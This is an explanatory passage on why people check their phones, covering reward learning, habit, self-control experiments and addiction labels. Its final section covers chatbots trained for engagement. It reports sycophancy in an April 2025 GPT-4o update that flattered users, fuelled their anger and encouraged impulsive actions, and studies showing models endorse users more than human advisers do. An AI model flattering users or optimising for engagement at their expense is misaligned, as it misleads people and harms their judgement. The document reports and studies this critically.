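| Fixed interval | The first after each full minute | Little pressing at first, more as the minute ends |
| Variable interval | The first after an unpredictable wait | Slower, steady pressing |

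Once the food stops, animals that received it for only some presses also tend to keep pressing longer than those that received it for every press.

A simple learning rule describes how expectations form under such conditions:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the learner expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far each error moves the expectation. Suppose one phone check in five brings something good (counted as 1) and the others bring nothing (counted as 0). The expectation then settles near 0.2. A good check gives an error of +0.8 and an empty one −0.2, so one good check balances four empty ones. If α is 0.1, a good check raises the expectation from 0.2 to 0.28, while an empty one lowers it only to 0.18.

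This shows why a run of empty checks may do little to discourage someone. But the rule doesn't make unpredictable rewards especially attractive, because a guaranteed reward of 0.2 at every check would produce the same expectation.

The rule also wrongly predicts what happens when rewards stop. After ten unrewarded checks, an expectation of 0.2 falls to about 0.07, while the expectation of someone whose checks had always been rewarded falls from 1 to about 0.35. The rule therefore predicts that the second person will keep checking for longer, but in the animal experiments, the animals used to occasional food persisted longer. A more likely explanation is that they take longer to notice the change. If one check in five is normally rewarded, ten unrewarded checks in a row will happen by chance about 11% of the time.

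Veissière and Stendel (2018) argue in *Hypernatural Monitoring* that phone notifications provoke strong anticipation because they are unpredictable. They cite recordings from a primate's dopamine cells, which help the brain learn about rewards. The cells' sustained activity was greatest when the chance of a reward was 50%, the point of maximum uncertainty. However, they present no data from phone users, and they don't show that close to half of people's phone checks bring a reward.

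### Likes and the timing of posts

Researchers have tested reward learning on social media on a large scale, but for posting rather than checking. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. Their model, adapted from a theory of how quickly animals press levers, assumes that people weigh the effort of posting again soon against the likes they miss by waiting. When likes have recently come at a high average rate, people miss more of them by waiting, so they should post sooner.

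The data fitted this prediction. Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when the model estimated their average reward rate as high than when it estimated it as low. For about 70% of users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which likes had no effect.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes on an imitation social network for 25 minutes. Each post received between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. Participants took 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. This is good evidence that likes influence posting, but it doesn't test the effect of unpredictability, because the two ranges are equally wide and the number of likes was therefore equally hard to guess in both halves.

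*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) added habit to the explanation. In the model, habit is a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace, regardless of how many likes come in. A combination of reward learning and habit fitted the timing of 2,696 Twitter users' posts better than either alone, and better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Frequent posters relied more on habit, but the association was weak. The researchers found no link between their measures of learning or habit and how happy people said they were.

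People may post at a steady pace for reasons other than habit, such as a job that requires regular posts. Posting is also very different from checking a phone. These Twitter users typically went about two days between posts, while the people in Heitmayer's videos went about five minutes between phone interactions. Posting also takes some effort and thought, whereas people can glance at a lock screen without noticing they have done it.

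### How far the slot-machine comparison goes

Many writers compare phones to slot machines. Fabio, Stracuzzi and Lo Faro (2022), in *Problematic Smartphone Use Leads to Behavioral and Cognitive Self-Control Deficits*, make the comparison on the grounds that both reward people from time to time without any discernible pattern. As an explanation of why people check, it has three premises:

1. Checking a phone brings rewards unpredictably.
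2. The rewards depend on checks as a slot machine's payouts depend on plays.
3. Unpredictability is what keeps people checking, over and above the value of what they find.

Phones reward people unpredictably, since nobody knows exactly when a friend will write or which post will be funny. On a slot machine, every play is a new chance to win, so playing twice as fast produces twice as many wins on average. But checking for messages twice as often only finds them sooner, because it doesn't make friends write more. This makes messages closer to a variable-interval schedule, where animals press a lever more slowly than they do when rewards depend on the number of presses.

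If messages arrive at random, averaging two an hour, someone who checks every five minutes will find a new one on about 15% of checks, and someone who checks every minute will find one on about 3%. Checking more often therefore makes each check less likely to turn up a message, whereas betting faster doesn't change a gambler's chance of winning each bet.

Scrolling through a feed is more like playing a slot machine, because each swipe brings a new item and more swipes bring more good ones. But the recommendation system chooses the items to suit the user, whereas a slot machine's results are random.

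Checking a phone and finding nothing new also differs from losing a bet. The gambler has lost money and learned nothing useful. Oulasvirta and colleagues point out that an inbox with no new messages still has some value, because it tells people that they are up to date. If they checked to see whether anyone needed them, an empty inbox answers that question.

Hardly any direct evidence shows that unpredictability keeps people checking their phones. In *Beyond physical isolation*, Peng, Wang and Li (2026) think that uncertain rewards may help explain repeated checking, but warn against treating findings from general reward experiments as direct evidence about phones. Researchers could test the idea by sending two groups the same number of messages, one group at announced times and the other at random times, and comparing how often people looked. Until someone does this, uncertain reward is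 a reasonable description of scrolling, but largely a conjecture about why people look at their phones every few minutes.

### Wanting without liking

People may also feel a growing urge to check their phones while enjoying it less. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. Some drug users, for instance, increasingly crave a drug as they enjoy it less.

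Veissière and Stendel describe how dopamine might drive phone checking. Dopamine cells at first respond to an unexpected reward, but once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they respond to the cue instead. If the reward then doesn't arrive, their activity drops below its resting level. Someone who hears a phone buzz would therefore feel most of the pull before seeing the message, and might be disappointed by what it says.

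Some user reports fit this account. Teenagers quoted in *Contextualizing adolescents’ self-awareness of problematic mobile phone use* kept reopening apps even when they knew there was nothing new to see. One of Heitmayer's participants spent an hour cooking, then looked at her phone for fifteen minutes while the food went cold. When she watched a video of this, she could not understand why she had done it despite being so hungry.

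But habit explains these cases equally well, because a cue can start a habitual action directly, without any urge. To tell habit from urge, researchers would have to ask people repeatedly how much they wanted to check their phones and how much they enjoyed it, and see whether the gap between the two grew over months. The argument that this happens with phones currently rests on studies of other rewards, and Veissière and Stendel themselves say that the brain chemistry of smartphone addiction is unknown.

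### Boredom and low mood

Boredom can be a cue to check a phone, and relief from boredom can be the reward. In a diary study by Oulasvirta and colleagues, Finnish students did most of their habitual checking in lectures, on journeys, and at home in the mornings and evenings, usually when they were alone. They checked clearly less at weekends, when they slept late and saw friends. One student checked Facebook and email about every half hour, whenever revision became boring. Another said that a short look at the news during a lecture made it easier to concentrate again, so checking a phone because of boredom isn't always a waste of time.

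*Differential Effects of Short- and Long-Term Negative Affect on Smartphone Usage* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found no detectable increase in app launches or time spent using apps on days when people felt worse. Both should rise on such days if phones relieve unpleasant feelings in general. Software logged the phone use of 37 adults in eastern China for about a month, and the participants rated their mood each evening. On average, they launched apps 184 times a day and used them for just over five hours.

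Longer-lasting distress, which the researchers measured once with a questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress, had no overall link with phone use either. But greater distress went with fewer app launches among people who felt in control of their lives, and with more launches among those who put outcomes down to luck or circumstances. The researchers suggest that people in the second group gradually learn to reach for the phone for relief, until the habit no longer depends on how they feel that day.

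That would explain why daily mood made no difference, but 37 people is a very small sample for this kind of comparison. An evening rating of the whole day also can't show whether ten dull minutes in the afternoon led someone to check their phone. The study therefore counts against the idea that people use their phones more on bad days, but provides little evidence about boredom from one moment to the next.

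### Fear of missing out and keeping track of others

*The relationship between fear of missing out and mobile phone addiction* defines fear of missing out as a diffuse anxiety about missing out on other people's good experiences or something else of interest. Checking the phone relieves this anxiety for a while, and that relief may make people more likely to check again.

Surveys regularly link fear of missing out to heavy phone use, but it is hard to tell which causes which. When Fabio and colleagues asked 111 people to limit their phone use to an hour a day for three days, heavier users found this harder and scored higher on fear of missing out. But someone who normally spends four hours a day on the phone has to give up three, while someone who spends seventy minutes gives up only ten minutes. The heavier users' difficulty may therefore reflect the size of the cut as much as any lack of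 self-control.

*Smartphone Restriction and Its Effect on Subjective Withdrawal Related Scores* suggests that being without a phone can itself cause fear of missing out. The 67 people who went without their phones for 72 hours reported more of it than the 60 who kept theirs, although the difference was only just statistically significant. Some of this fear may therefore be a sensible reaction to being cut off rather than an existing trait.

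The worry can also be well founded. Heitmayer's participants said their friends got angry at late replies, because everyone knew the participants had their phones with them. One man went to the bathroom to answer his messages when he was with other people. Someone in this position has a practical reason to check often, and reassuring them won't change what their friends expect.

Veissière and Stendel attribute phone checking to a much older human need to watch other people and to know that others are watching us. They argue that mobile technology isn't addictive in itself, and that phones appeal to us because they bring news of other people and show us what those people think of us. They note that people spend most of their phone time on social activities, and that those who use phones mainly for social purposes form habits faster. Using WhatsApp was also the most common activity in Heitmayer's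 recordings, ahead of looking at the lock screen and using Instagram.

The theory becomes less convincing as it broadens the meaning of "social". Veissière and Stendel count reading the news as social because it means learning from others, and solitary games as social because they rehearse competition. With a definition that broad, it is hard to imagine any phone use that would count against the theory. A narrower claim, that messages and reactions from people one knows are the strongest rewards on a phone, would be easier to test and is probably right for many users.

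### What happens when the notifications stop

Notifications may not be the main cue for checking, since people who turned them off didn't check less in one experiment. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) reports a preregistered study of 205 people, some of whom disabled their notifications for a week while software logged their phone use. Those who did so checked their phones as often as before, spent as long on them, and felt no less distracted and no more in control. The result was the same whether or not people were prone to fear of missing out.

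This mainly rules out one kind of cue, so it is a less serious problem for the cue account than it looks. Notifications started only 11% of the interactions in Heitmayer's recordings. If that share is typical, turning them all off would directly prevent about one check in nine, and a few extra checks would make up the difference. A week may also be too short to weaken a habit people have had for years. According to Veissière and Stendel, most phone users have felt a vibration that never happened, so silencing a phone doesn't remove the cue entirely.

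Turning notifications off can also give people a new reason to check. Without alerts, they can't assume from silence that nothing has arrived, so they have to look. One of Heitmayer's participants had switched off many of her notifications for some peace, and found herself checking more often to see whether anything had come up.

Delivering notifications in batches may avoid this difficulty, because people know when the next ones will come. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues report that batching improved well-being in a randomised trial. That is a reason to try it, but the improvement doesn't show that people checked their phones less. It also doesn't show that unpredictability was the problem, because batching changes how often people are interrupted too.

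Of the cues researchers have tested, seeing the phone has the best evidence for an effect on checking, though that evidence comes from a small experiment by Li and colleagues. For someone who wants to check their phone less while working, putting it in a bag therefore looks more promising than silencing it and leaving it on the desk.

### Habitual and compulsive checking

A teacher and an estate agent might each look at their phones 90 times a day. The teacher looks while the kettle boils, in the lift and between lessons, and rarely remembers doing it. At her son's school play she leaves the phone in her coat and doesn't think about it until she gets home.

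The estate agent has promised his partner not to look at his phone during dinner. He remembers the promise, but he grows more and more tense until he makes an excuse to leave the table and checks. He finds nothing new, and ten minutes later he feels the same tension. He also looks at his phone while driving, although he has already had one minor accident, which frightened him badly.

The teacher's checking is habitual and the estate agent's is compulsive, though a log of their phone use might look the same. According to Koban, a habit prepares an action automatically, but people can usually stop the action if they intend to. Compulsive checking involves an urge that people can't resist, even when giving in has serious consequences. The teacher checks because she isn't paying attention to what she is doing, while the estate agent checks even though he is paying close attention. Whether his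 checking amounts to an addiction is a separate, clinical question.

Koban measured habitual and compulsive checking in surveys of 1,922 Americans and 2,107 Indonesians aged 16 to 25. The habit questions covered automatic, unnoticed checking, and the compulsion questions covered urgency and lack of control. The answers formed two distinct groups, but people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other (correlations of about 0.67), so real cases are often less clear-cut than the teacher and the estate agent. A questionnaire can show that people find an urge hard to resist, but not that they can't resist it.

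The Americans scored slightly higher on habitual checking, by 0.08 standard deviations, and the Indonesians scored higher on compulsive checking, by 0.40. The larger difference may be real, or it may come from translation or from how readily people in each country agree with such statements. Koban's tests showed that most of the questions worked similarly in the two languages, which makes comparing relationships between answers safer than comparing average scores.

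Peng and colleagues suggest that managing cues may be enough for habitual checking, while people who have lost control of their phone use may need help with sleep, self-regulation and whatever they are using the phone to cope with. Koban's American data are consistent with this. Among people who set themselves rules about when to use their phones, the link between habitual checking and digital stress, such as feeling overloaded or constantly on call, was weaker than among people who didn't, while the link between compulsive checking and stress was stronger. The Indonesian data showed neither pattern.

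One survey can't show whether the rules made compulsive checkers more stressed or whether the most stressed were more likely to make rules. But a ban on phones at dinner could affect the two people differently. The teacher would notice her hand moving towards the phone and leave the phone alone. The estate agent already has such a rule and breaks it every evening.

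## How much phone use is unwanted, and when it is addiction

The estate agent who breaks his own rule every evening uses his phone more than he wants to, and may also be addicted to it. People often confuse four descriptions of phone use, and each needs its own evidence.

| Description | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Much more time than most people spend | A log of screen time |
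| Regretted use | Time the person later wishes they had spent differently | Their own view of it afterwards |
| Self-control problem | More use than the person would choose for themselves in advance | A gap between earlier choices and later use, or demand for limits on oneself |
| Addiction, in the clinical sense | Loss of control that continues despite serious harm, typically with cravings and withdrawal | An assessment of symptoms and of the damage to work, health or relationships |

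A courier who navigates by phone all day uses it heavily but has nothing to regret. Someone who watches a bad film to the end may regret it, but only because they expected it to be better.

Many people say they use their phones too much. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) surveyed 1,933 American adults. Of these, 42% said they used their phones the right amount and 0.5% said too little. The rest said too much, and on average would ideally have cut their use by 34%. But people can say this without having to act on it, and only 23% of the sample were moderately or very interested in setting time limits. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which people's choices had consequences.

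### Paying people to cut back

The participants had responded to Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. From spring to summer 2020, software recorded the time each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They averaged 153 minutes a day on these, out of 333 minutes on the phone altogether.

A randomly chosen quarter of participants were offered $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. So people valued more than a third of their time on these apps at less than $2.50 an hour.

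After the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. This lasting effect shows that using the apps less now leads to using them less later, which economists call habit formation.

Habit formation here means more than a learned link between a cue and an action. People may have stopped reaching for the phone automatically, but they may also have lost touch with online friends and had less to come back for. Forming a habit isn't necessarily bad for people, since practising the piano also makes someone more likely to play it later.

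### Choosing one's own limits

To look for self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues gave 60% of participants, again chosen at random, a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so people had to decide before temptation arose. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 89% set limits that would have reduced their normal use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. Use of the six types of app fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

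People who always stick to their plans don't need such a tool, so wanting one suggests that a person expects to give in later. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Curiosity or a wish to please the researchers may explain some of this demand, but the tool still reduced use by 19 minutes a day in the final week.

The limits reduced total phone use by less, because people spent about 12 of the 22 minutes on other apps. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and think the tool would have had less effect without this help. Only about 5% of the people they first surveyed were already using an app to limit their phone use.

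### How 22 minutes becomes 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on these apps. The estimate is about twice the 16% reduction in the experiment because it includes the long-run effect of habit.

They start with the first three weeks of the limits, when use fell by 24.3 minutes a day, and assume that the limits completely removed the self-control problem. They then use the bonus to estimate how much habit adds. A cut of 56 minutes a day in one three-week period led to a cut of 19 minutes a day in the next, so each minute cut carried over as 0.34 minutes (19 ÷ 56). The cut in the following period implies a further direct carry-over of about 0.10 minutes, and they assume that the carry-over keeps shrinking at the same rate after that. Across all later periods, the direct carry-over from each minute cut adds up to about 0.49 minutes.

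Each extra minute of steady daily use therefore eventually adds 0.49 minutes. Those 0.49 minutes add 0.49 times as much again, and so on:

1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96

24.3 × 1.96 ≈ 48 minutes a day

48 ÷ 153 ≈ 31%

For someone who spends 150 minutes a day on these apps, 31% is about 46 minutes. But according to a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

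The 48 minutes depends on the model, unlike the 22 minutes, which was measured. If the model is right, the limits should have become more effective as people's habits weakened, but their effect declined slightly. The researchers suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded. On the other hand, the figure is higher than 31% under most of their alternative assumptions, and also when the sample is adjusted to resemble American adults. The figure covers web browsing as well as social media, and dates from the start of the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms.

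Unwanted use may also harm people less than the number of minutes suggests. In the model, a charge of $1.09 an hour would reduce use to the level people would choose in advance, and overuse does the average person about 22 cents' worth of harm a day. The figure is low because people get nearly as much from the extra minutes as from whatever else they would have done. However, the researchers could not measure the effects of years of heavy use, so the true harm may be greater.

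### When nobody wants to leave alone

People can also use an app more than they would like because everyone around them uses it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because their answers determined whether they could later receive a real offer to deactivate their accounts. The table shows the average answers among each platform's users.

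| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| The student, while other participants at their university are also asked to leave | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| All participants at their university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would want to be paid $55 to leave alone but would pay $24 for everyone to leave together. These answers are consistent because someone who leaves alone misses whatever their friends are sharing, while a group that leaves together has much less to miss. Among students who used a platform they wished they could switch off for everyone, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

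A student with perfect self-control could be in the same position, and a time limit would not help. The clearest evidence comes from students who did not use the platforms. They had no use of their own to control, but 83% of TikTok's non-users and 56% of Instagram's would have paid something for a shared break.

This is another reason not to infer from people's behaviour that a product benefits them. The usual method would count the $55 as TikTok's value to its user. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that both platforms benefit students by that method but harm them once the calculation includes the effects on non-users.

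The result is less clear for Instagram, since only 46% of its users would have paid for everyone to leave. For TikTok, 60% of users would have paid for a shared four-week break, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without the app. Some may just have liked the idea of a month off. Students were not hostile to apps in general, since only 5% wanted a world without Maps, which the researchers included for comparison.

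People in this kind of trap need a way to leave together. American parents have tried something similar with Wait Until 8th, a pledge not to give children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect once ten families from the same grade and school have signed.

### What counts as an addiction

Economists define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem, and by that definition Allcott and colleagues conclude that many people are addicted to social media. Both parts are measurable, but the definition sets no minimum severity, so it would cover someone who uses social media for five minutes a day more than they planned and finds it slightly harder to stop the next day.

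Clinicians look for a cluster of symptoms. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) lists difficulty controlling use, cravings, withdrawal symptoms, and continuing despite harm or the risk of it. Many clinicians also look for tolerance, which means needing more to get the same effect. By these criteria, the estate agent might well count as addicted, while the teacher, who checks just as often, would not.

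The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder as an addiction, so an addiction doesn't have to involve a drug. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, also recognises a disorder of digital gaming. Neither manual includes addiction to social media or the internet in general. Researchers therefore rely on questionnaires, and their estimates of how common addiction is depend heavily on where they set the threshold.

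In Allcott and colleagues' survey, 84% of people often or always had at least one of seven milder signs, such as checking the phone on waking, and 41% had at least one of nine more serious signs, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down. But each serious sign affected only 11% of people on average, and having one is far from having all nine.

The Bergen scale, a common questionnaire, is much stricter. It scores six symptoms from 1 to 5, and *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives a threshold of 24 out of 30, which requires an average of 4 per symptom. Someone with the highest score for one symptom and the lowest for the rest gets only 10.

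### Feeling addicted

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood asked 380 American Instagram users, roughly representative of the country's users, how addicted they felt and what symptoms they had. According to Nature Asia, 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2%, or about eight people, had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. So at least eight in nine of those who felt addicted lacked these symptoms.

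Part of the gap probably comes from how people use the word "addicted" in everyday speech. In *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students*, one student called herself addicted because she constantly worried about keeping her phone charged. Anderson and Wood suspect that news coverage also contributes. They found 4,383 American articles from a three-year period that mentioned "social media addiction" and only 50 that mentioned "social media habit". These counts don't show whether the articles changed how readers see themselves.

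Anderson and Wood then tested whether the addiction label does harm, using another 824 Instagram users. Those who first thought about their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more for their overuse. If people who feel less in control also stop trying to cut down, calling a habit an addiction could make it harder to change. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured feelings and not later use. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the comparison group did not reflect on their use beforehand. Thinking about overuse without calling it an addiction might therefore have had a similar effect.

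Two Spanish psychologists commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain. Natalia Martín-María objected that the survey participants averaged 44 years old, and wanted the study repeated with people aged 12 to 30, who tend to use such platforms most. Esther Rincón praised the research but said that clinicians see very serious cases, including children whose social media use has led to failure at school and family conflict. She added that patients rarely seek help for Instagram itself. They usually come with another problem, such as anxiety, depression or drug addiction, and the digital problem emerges later.

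A survey of 380 adults can't rule out such cases, and a disorder can exist without being listed in a diagnostic manual. But clinicians see only people who are already in difficulty, so their experience can't show how common the problem is. When a patient is also depressed, it is hard to tell whether the phone use is a separate disorder or a way of coping with the depression.

The case for the diagnosis is weakest on tolerance and withdrawal, for which Peng and colleagues find little direct evidence. According to Fabio and colleagues, people who gave up their phones in the 72-hour experiment described earlier also reported more withdrawal symptoms. But three days without maps, messages or a camera would irritate almost anyone. To show withdrawal, researchers would have to distinguish craving for the phone from irritation at losing a useful tool.

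On present evidence, mild self-control problems are common among adults and anything like clinical addiction is rare. Much less is known about teenagers, whom neither Allcott and colleagues nor Anderson and Wood studied.

### Leaving Facebook and blocking the internet

If unwanted use makes people unhappy, they should feel better when they stop. In an earlier experiment that Allcott and colleagues describe, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks spent an hour less on it each day, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They report that in a later experiment, deactivating Facebook or Instagram for five more weeks improved a related measure by about 0.05 standard deviations.

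The bonus for using apps less also raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better and were less distracted. It had no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. In all these experiments, most of the participants' friends stayed online, so the results can't show how people would feel if everyone left.

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, tried a more drastic change by asking 467 American and Canadian iPhone users to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still make calls, send texts and go online with a computer. Half began at once, and the other half waited two weeks. The researchers measured attention with a five-minute test in which people had to press a key for pictures of cities but not for occasional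 pictures of mountains.

| Outcome | Blocked group: before | Blocked group: after two weeks | Waiting group: before | Waiting group: after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone screen time (minutes a day) | 314 | 161 | 336 | 322 |
| Well-being (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 5.05 | 4.45 | 4.54 |
| Mental health (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 5.22 | 4.45 | 4.49 |
| Attention test (accuracy score) | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.85 | 2.81 |

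The waiting group improved by similar amounts when its turn came. In text messages during the first two weeks, the blocked group rated its mood at 6.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.0 for the waiting group. Two weeks after the block ended, the blocked group's screen time was still 49 minutes a day below its starting level, which fits the evidence for habit formation.

This effect on well-being is roughly 0.27 standard deviations, about three times that of deactivating Facebook, after subtracting the waiting group's change and dividing by the spread of people's answers. Castelo and colleagues say it is five times as large, but they divided each average change by the spread of people's changes, which is usually smaller than the spread of their answers and so makes effects look larger. Their claim that the effect on depression is larger than that of antidepressants is misleading because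 drug trials normally use a placebo, whereas these participants knew what they were getting and may have expected to feel better. Expectations are less likely to explain the better attention scores.

Mood in the blocked group rose gradually over the two weeks, which suggests that withdrawal was not common. However, only 119 of the 467 people, about a quarter, kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days, and those who felt worst without the internet could have lifted the block.

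### Who volunteers

Most people in these trials want to cut down. In Castelo and colleagues' sample, 83% were clearly motivated to use their phones less, and those who completed the study had started with better mental health and attention than those who dropped out. When Fabio and colleagues advertised their three-day restriction on WhatsApp, 57 people responded, but 12 of them, including ten computer science students, withdrew when they learned they would have to limit their phone use. The trial in *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem* accepted only students who used social media for at least two hours a day and had no current symptoms of depression.

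The benefits may therefore be smaller for people who are content with their phone use. It is unclear whether they are larger or smaller for people with a serious problem, because such people tend to be excluded from trials or to drop out.

Using a smartphone less may work better than giving it up. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* summarises a German experiment in which some people gave up their smartphones for a week and others used them an hour less a day. Both groups became more satisfied with their lives and less anxious and depressed, but four months later the benefits were larger and more stable among those who had only cut down.

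### Making people wait

Some apps, such as One Sec and ScreenZen, make people wait briefly before another app opens. Like a time limit, the pause helps people resist temptation, but they can still open the app if they need it. If the urge passes quickly, even a short wait could be enough. A pause might also stop habitual checks by giving people time to notice what they are doing.

Allcott and colleagues tested this in their experiment. When participants reached a time limit, some could extend it immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and the rest could not extend it at all. In June 2026 the researchers were still preparing the comparison for publication, so the best length for a pause is still unknown. A delay may also work differently in the middle of a long session than before a quick check. Many checks take only seconds, so even a ten-second wait would make them much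 less convenient.

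## Chatbots that hold attention

A chatbot that people returned to every day out of habit or fondness could hold their attention as a feed does and also try to persuade them. People who worry about this assume that companies build chatbots to bring users back, that users become attached to them, and that attached users are easier to persuade. There is reasonable evidence for the first two, but hardly anyone has tested the third.

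### How engagement enters training

Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to artificial friends and fictional characters, has optimised its chatbots directly for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a second model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply, then used the predictions to choose between the chatbot's drafts. In tests on real users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. Researchers later used the same reply-selection method to make political chatbots more persuasive, so a developer could select replies for both engagement and persuasion.

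Meta has trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions. Users of Meta AI give hearts to only about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They added a reward for predicted hearts to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. Real users gave 9.7% more hearts when the new reward had a weight of 0.1, and 28% more when it had a weight of 0.3.

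A 28% rise takes the rate from about 10 hearts per 10,000 replies to about 13. But scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the chatbot's tone became more "bubbly". When the researchers trained the model too strongly to earn hearts, it learned to end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often give hearts as they leave.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether people accomplish what they came to do than how much time they spend. But the company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign of usefulness.

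The purpose of other features is harder to establish. Memory lets a chatbot continue an earlier conversation, follow-up questions encourage users to send another message, and users can come to miss a companion persona. Any of these could increase engagement, but each also has an ordinary use. A good doctor, for example, remembers patients and asks them questions. Without internal records, outsiders can only infer that a company added such a feature to keep people talking.

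Advertising gives companies another reason to want more conversations. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI selects advertisements using the context and intent of the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, signals from the person's wider use of ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't allow political advertisements, or place any advertisements near sensitive content such as personal health conversations. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI makes the commercial argument that relevant options have real value when people are "close to a decision". The claim that advertising will change ChatGPT's own replies is a further inference.

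### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Chatbots rewarded for pleasing users can learn to flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update within days. As well as flattering users, the updated model fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The chatbot's memory feature also made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the small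 group of users who tried it liked it, so the company released it.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) cite four employees who said that people who tried this version were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. In its own account, OpenAI mentions usage patterns only as something it generally looks at in such tests. If the employees are right, flattery improved one of the company's main measures of success, though this doesn't mean that anyone intended to make the model flattering.

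Training a chatbot on user ratings teaches it to agree with people, because people tend to prefer replies that take their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. On a seven-point scale, people with the endorsing version ended up about one point surer that they were in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

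The same researchers found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The 51% can't be fairly compared with a human rate, because the researchers picked only posts where users had voted against the writer.

Developers can reduce flattery, but some users miss it. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting people choose a personality, such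 as "friendly" or "candid". Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and the models Cheng and colleagues tested, so these findings don't measure how much the models of late 2026 flatter people.

### A month with a friendlier model

The best experiment on attachment comes from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot by adjusting the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.1. The friendliest joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user's life, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version, to personal or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without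 memory of earlier conversations.

| Outcome (0 to 100 scale) | Friendly versions compared with cold ones (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the chatbot was, whole month | +0.2 (may be chance) |
| Sadness when conversations ended, whole month | +6.0 |
| Relying on the chatbot, for instance by acting on its advice | +2.7 |
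| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

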